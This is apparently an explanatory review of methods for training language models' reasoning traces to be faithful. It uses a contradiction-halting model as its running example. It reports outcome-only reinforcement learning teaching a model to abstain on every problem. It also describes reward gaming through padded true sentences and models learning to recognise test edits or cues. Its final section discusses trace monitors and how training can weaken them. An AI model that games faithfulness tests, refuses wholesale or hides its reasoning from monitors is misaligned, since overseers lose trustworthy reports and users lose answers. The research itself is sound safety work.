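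During training, a separate classifier checks every sentence in the trace against the passage. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the trace gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1, before deductions for repetition. Without those deductions, a model can earn rewards by writing true sentences that add nothing. A halting model could do the same by repeating that Anne is green or blue.

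FaithRL also cuts a trace just before its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new ending from there. Suppose the original trace earns a total reward of 0 and the new one earns 1. The sentences they share receive the average, 0.5, while the new ending receives 1 and the old ending receives 0, so the model can learn where the reasoning went wrong.

The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that the passage supported, and the second is a score out of 100 for how closely the answers matched the reference answers.

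| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The second cut at the trace seems to account for much of the gain in supported answers. Without it, 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were supported, barely more than before training. With the full method, the share of unsupported sentences in traces with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% on the news questions.

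As this model trained on the outcome reward, its answers became better supported, but the reward made the reasoning in its traces less well supported. The last stage of Conflict-Aware Fusion uses the same kind of reward, so it may have the same problem.

Nie and colleagues argue that a wrong step matters even when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported statements, and the DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. That figure overstates the usual risk, because for each case they chose whichever of five candidate questions caused the most errors.

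For Anne's problem, a logic program could check each deduction and the verdict exactly, without a fallible classifier. A trace with a false verdict would lose reward. But a trace with four correct deductions and a correct verdict would earn full reward even if the model had ignored all of them when it answered.

### Training the answer to change with the trace

Other methods are meant to create that missing dependence. An early example is FRODO, from *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024). The paper measures how much of a question's effect on the answer passes through the trace. It also measures how models with fewer than 20 billion parameters respond to traces written by GPT-4. This helps separate a model's ability to write good reasoning from its tendency to follow it, much as a forced verdict does for a halting model.

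Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, build the test into the loss. A later version of the paper calls the approach causal consistency regularisation. In each training step:

1. The model writes a trace $T$ and an answer $Y$ to a question $X$.
2. An editor model changes an operation in the trace, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, to produce $T'$.
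3. A checker confirms that the original trace was valid and the edited one is not. Otherwise the model trains only on the ordinary loss.
4. The model computes its answer probabilities again with the edited trace.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(Y_{\text{true}} \mid T, X) - \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(Y \mid T, X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid T', X)\big)$$

The first term rewards the correct answer. The second, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the model for changing its answer probabilities when its reasoning is corrupted. The LIRE stage of Conflict-Aware Fusion instead penalises the same kind of divergence when a change shouldn't affect the output.

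The main experiments used Llama-2-13B. The table below compares the methods on ProofWriter's rule puzzles. The last column counts only questions that the model originally answered correctly.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers that changed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Process supervision | 77.5% | 41.3% |
| Process reward model | 77.1% | 47.9% |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | 76.1% | 82.3% |

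The two middle methods supervise individual steps. They more than doubled the share of answers that changed when the trace was broken, so rewarding sound reasoning may lead a model to use it. But more than half of the answers stayed the same. Training directly for sensitivity did much better and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, though it did so well partly because the training and the test used the same kind of edit. With kinds of edit not used in training, between 64% and 76% of answers changed.

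A model might also change its answer because it has learned to spot that something in the trace is wrong, without using the trace to work out the new answer. Akter and colleagues found that always making the same substitution was less effective than using a trained editor, with 71.3% against 85.1% of answers changing on school mathematics problems. They interpret the higher score as genuine faithfulness, but a model could also score highly by detecting damage to the trace rather than following it.

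In their example, someone changes a subtraction to an addition, so that the trace reads "20 + 8 = 12". Ordinary models still answer 12, while the specially trained model answers 28, following the written operation but overriding the written result. A useful control would be an error in a step that the answer doesn't depend on. If the trace about Anne wrongly mentions that tall people are young, a model that only detects an error in the trace may change its answer, but one that uses the relevant deductions should not.

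If a halting model were trained on edits that replace "contradiction" with "consistent", the loss would push it towards True after the edit, even though the premises still conflict. As printed, the formula also has no upper limit on the reward for changing the answer. If the edit lowers the probability of False from 0.98 to 0.02, the divergence is about 3.7, and if it lowers it to 0.001, the divergence is about 6.7. The reward would keep growing as the model became more certain of an answer that the benchmark marks wrong.

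### Rewarding traces that help an observer predict behaviour

A trace can be useful to a reader without controlling the answer. Hase and Potts reward traces that help another model, the simulator, predict how the model that wrote the trace would answer a different question. In their main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the simulator has to predict the model's answer when the cue is removed.

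If the simulator predicts wrongly, the trained model rewrites its own trace to state more openly how the cue affected it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then raises the probability of good traces $r^+$ and lowers that of bad traces $r^-$, together with their answers $y^+$ and $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

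The weight $R$ depends on whether the trace helps or misleads the simulator compared with giving it the answer alone, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The full formula adds a tiny constant inside the second logarithm to keep it finite. The model also trains on answers to the questions without cues, which keeps those answers stable.

This works well for cues that favour an answer. On questions about whether one sentence entails another, a monitor reading the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer before training and 87% after. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. The trained model is just as deferential as before, but its traces now show this. For example, when a user suggests that eating a husband's doughnut is morally acceptable, the model argues that it isn't, then writes that it will adjust its response to the user's view.

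Smaller models benefited too. On unfamiliar cues, the monitor's G-mean rose from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B and 70% for Qwen3-235B. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten.

The method largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. If they are right, halting models may have a similar problem, because negation makes Anne's second fact conflict with the others.

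Generic changes to the question, such as asking about the least instead of the most, produced gains of only about two percentage points. Hase and Potts trained models separately for cues and for generic changes and found no transfer between the two settings. A halting model would therefore probably need training on changes to premises.

For example, the simulator could read the trace for Anne's contradictory problem and predict the answer after someone replaces "young people are nice" with "young people are quiet". The preferred template in Conflict-Aware Fusion would give the simulator almost no useful information for this prediction. A trace naming the relevant rule would help, so this reward should favour specific reasons. But because the reward would depend only on the simulator's prediction, a model that detected the conflict internally and reported it accurately could earn the full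 reward even if the report had no effect on its answer.

### Hiding the question from parts of the reasoning

Instead of training a model to use its trace, developers can withhold the information it would need to bypass it. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, divide the work between separately trained models, each with 7 billion parameters:

- The selection model sees the question and all the statements, and picks the numbers of the statements to combine.
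- The inference model sees only those statements and writes what follows from them. It doesn't see the question, so it can't work backwards from the desired answer.
- The halter sees the question and the latest inference. It either gives an answer or returns "Unknown", in which case the reasoning continues.

If the halter hasn't answered after a set number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown". For the science questions, the halter first decides whether it can answer, then chooses the option closest to the inference. For ProofWriter, a single call returns True, False or Unknown. The training examples use "Unknown" as the target after every intermediate inference and the correct answer after the last one.

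Creswell and Shanahan tested how much the systems relied on the available information by removing the facts from ProofWriter problems and leaving only the rules, which made a valid derivation impossible. One comparison model wrote a whole proof before the answer, as a halting model does, and another was an earlier system for building proofs.

| System | Accuracy with facts and rules | Accuracy with rules only |
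|---|---|---|
| Selection, inference and halter | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| One model writes proof, then answer | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter with an answer added | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Without the facts, the divided system correctly declined to answer 69.7% of the time. The model that wrote a proof first lost only about four percentage points of accuracy, so valid reasoning from the facts can't explain most of its accuracy. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that it may have looked for rules whose conclusions matched the question. The model could still have based its answers on its proofs if it had invented the missing facts. The test therefore shows that the proofs were often unsound, but it doesn't show that the model answered without using them.

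Dividing the work means that an error in any round can make the later rounds wrong, so the system's accuracy was 38.4% on problems that needed five steps. Exploring several possible traces and keeping the most promising ones raised accuracy to 63.4% but required more calls to the models. When the researchers gave the halter correct proofs, it answered almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in building the proofs.

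This halter stops when it has enough information to answer, whereas a model trained to halt on contradictions stops when its premises conflict. Developers could adapt the design by giving the answering model only the query and the written trace in a fresh run, so that the premises could affect the answer only through the text. Blocking attention to the premises within the same run would be a weaker safeguard, because the hidden states at the trace's positions could still carry information that isn't in the text.

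This arrangement would guarantee that the verdict affects the answer, but it wouldn't show why the model wrote that verdict. The model writing the trace could still report a contradiction in response to the wording "not … or not …" without having found one.

The methods would treat two flawed traces for Anne's contradictory problem differently. In both, the final answer is False, as the benchmark requires.

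| Method | "Premises are consistent", then False | Correct verdict that the answer ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Full reward | Full reward |
| Checking each step | Lower reward | Full reward |
| Sensitivity to edits | No sensitivity term, because the trace is invalid | Pushes the answer to depend on the trace |
| Prediction by a simulator | Depends on whether the trace misleads it | Full reward if the trace allows correct predictions |
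| Answering from the trace alone | The answer can't come directly from the premises | Impossible for information found only in the premises |

Checking steps and training for sensitivity therefore complement each other, since each addresses a flaw that the other misses.

### Checking the reason for a refusal

A model that declines to answer can also give a wrong reason for declining. Abstain-R1 addresses this with its extra reward for stating what the question lacks. The equivalent for a halting model would be an extra reward for naming the conflicting premises. A model that reported a conflict between the wrong premises would then receive less reward than one that identified the right ones.

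The stated reason can determine the halt only if the clarification comes before the refusal. A clarification that comes afterward can't have caused the refusal, though it could still accurately report what the model had detected.

Rewarding the refusal alone can teach a model to refuse everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $c$ for a safe alternative such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. With $c = 0.4$, ordinary reinforcement learning taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base to abstain on every training problem. Once a model almost always abstains, nearly all its responses receive the same reward, so it has little to learn from.

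Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{correct}} + c\log(1 - p_{\text{error}})$$

The first logarithm falls steeply as correct answers become rare, which maintains the incentive to solve problems. With this objective and the same $c$, the small model ended training with 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions. On a set of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model made errors 8.9% of the time when prompted to be very cautious and 79.1% of the time when prompted to always attempt an answer. Its share of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious prompt.

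The trained models often expressed doubt before abstaining. In one trace, the model notes a discrepancy, writes that its derivation may contain a mistake and replies "I don't know". Arora and colleagues take such passages as signs that the model recognises its limits. But the reward depended only on the outcome, so the stated doubts could have led to the abstention or could just be text that usually precedes one. Replacing them with confident statements and regenerating the answer would help to distinguish these possibilities.

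### What a proof checker can certify

Contradictions allow a stricter check than doubts, because a program can verify a proof that premises conflict. Bao and colleagues propose an extension in which software translates the model's trace into a proof for Lean to check. Each step would earn +1 if Lean accepts it, −1 if it fails or introduces an inconsistency, and 0 if the trace is incomplete.

The premises in their pilot example are that all men are mortal, that Socrates is a man, and that Socrates is not mortal. The Lean proof derives from the first two that Socrates is mortal, which contradicts the third. The researchers wrote eight traces by hand. Three halted correctly, three continued deducing, and two contained code errors. Lean gave the expected reward for all eight, taking an average of 0.36 seconds each. One trace used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts files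 that contain it, so the researchers' software had to reject that trace separately.

Their larger check of the benchmark's labels covered 187 queries. A program generated the proofs, so the results don't concern reasoning written by a model.

| Type of problem | Queries that follow from the premises: proofs accepted | Other queries: disproofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
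| Redundant rule missing | 42 of 42 | None in the sample |
| Essential rule missing | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradictory | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| Total | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The figure on the right is low mainly because the benchmark and Lean use different kinds of logic. The benchmark labels a query False if it doesn't follow from the premises, whereas Lean requires a proof that the query is false, which a missing rule doesn't provide.

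The contradictory problems pose a more serious difficulty for training. A halting model should answer False to them, but Lean accepted proofs of all 12 queries that followed from the premises. For example, Lean can prove from Anne's colour that she is cold, without using the second fact. Bao and colleagues write that any trace claiming True would earn −1, because proving an arbitrary query from contradictory premises requires deriving the contradiction first, but these queries weren't arbitrary. To reward halting, the software has to require a proof of the contradiction itself, as it did in the pilot.

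One passage in the paper describes a pipeline that already uses Lean for step rewards on derivable queries, but the limitations section describes Lean as used only for verification so far and lists full training with it as a next step. The perfect benchmark scores come from the simpler outcome reward, so they don't show what training with Lean would achieve.

According to a comment in the researchers' code, Lean accepts the proof only if the model has genuinely identified both sides of the contradiction. Acceptance shows that the premises conflict and that the submitted proof is valid, but not that the model used the proof to decide. A model could halt because it recognised a sentence pattern and then write a proof it had learned to produce. The translation software might also supply details the model's trace left out.

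### A halting trace with parts that can be tested

A more informative trace would derive both conflicting statements, identify them and only then halt. For Anne's contradictory problem, it could read:

1. Anne is green or blue, and both green and blue people are cold, so Anne is cold.
2. Cold people are rough, so Anne is rough.
3. Rough people are young, so Anne is young.
4. Young people are nice, so Anne is nice.
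5. From lines 1 and 4, Anne is cold and nice.
6. The second fact is that Anne is not cold or not nice.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. Halt: Contradiction.

The final answer "Contradiction" avoids the ambiguity of "False". A program that applies the rules can generate such traces by recording which rule led to each conclusion, and Lean or a simpler checker can verify every line.

Each line also gives an experimenter something specific to change. In the tests below, the experimenter keeps the premises the same, changes or inserts one line, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue.

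| Change | Response of a model that follows its trace |
|---|---|
| Line 4 concludes that Anne is quiet | Finds no conflict and continues deducing |
| Line 6 gives the second fact as "not cold or not tall" | Finds no conflict and continues deducing |
| A new line after line 4 wrongly adds that Anne is tall | Reports the original conflict and halts |
| Line 7 states that lines 5 and 6 are compatible | Continues deducing |

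A model that halted in all four cases might be using the premises to correct the trace, or it might be ignoring the trace. As with forced verdicts, asking for an immediate answer as well would help distinguish the two. The third change controls for models that react to any error.

The reward could require the model to answer correctly, make valid deductions and name two statements that actually conflict. This would remove the reward for false verdicts and empty templates. Making the answer depend on the deductions would still require a sensitivity term or an answering model that sees only the trace.

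### When the test becomes the training target

The extra computation these methods need seems manageable. Akter and colleagues report that their method adds 8–10% to training time. Checking 11,200 traces in Lean, one for each preference pair in the main case, would take a little over an hour at 0.36 seconds each. The longer traces add more computation, because the model has to write them every time someone uses it. For very deep contradictions, they would also exceed the 512-token limit on the main case's fine-tuning examples.

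Relying on the trace can also make a model less reliable. Suppose the written check misses 1% of contradictions and a direct route from the premises to the answer misses 5%. A model that relies only on the written check misses 1%, but a model that halts when either route detects a contradiction would miss only 0.05% if their errors were independent. Real errors would probably overlap, and using two routes would also cause more false alarms, but training the answer to follow the written verdict even when it is wrong removes a possible safeguard. Developers could keep a backup outside the model, for example by having a separate program halt the system when a probe detects a conflict.

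Training on a faithfulness score also makes that score less trustworthy as a test. A model rewarded for changing its answer after an edit may learn to recognize the style of the edits, and one rewarded for acknowledging a cue's influence may learn which cues to acknowledge. Training directly on the text of a trace may also have wider effects. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, on 240 examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. Their average compliance with such instructions on a different set of tests rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, though the experiment didn't show that the reasoning became harder to monitor.

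Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training. For example, if a halting model trains on edited verdicts, they could test it on edited deductions and unfamiliar forms of contradiction. They could also copy hidden states between consistent and contradictory problems. The tests should include harmless edits too, because a model that changes its answer whenever anything looks unusual can score well if only sensitivity is measured.
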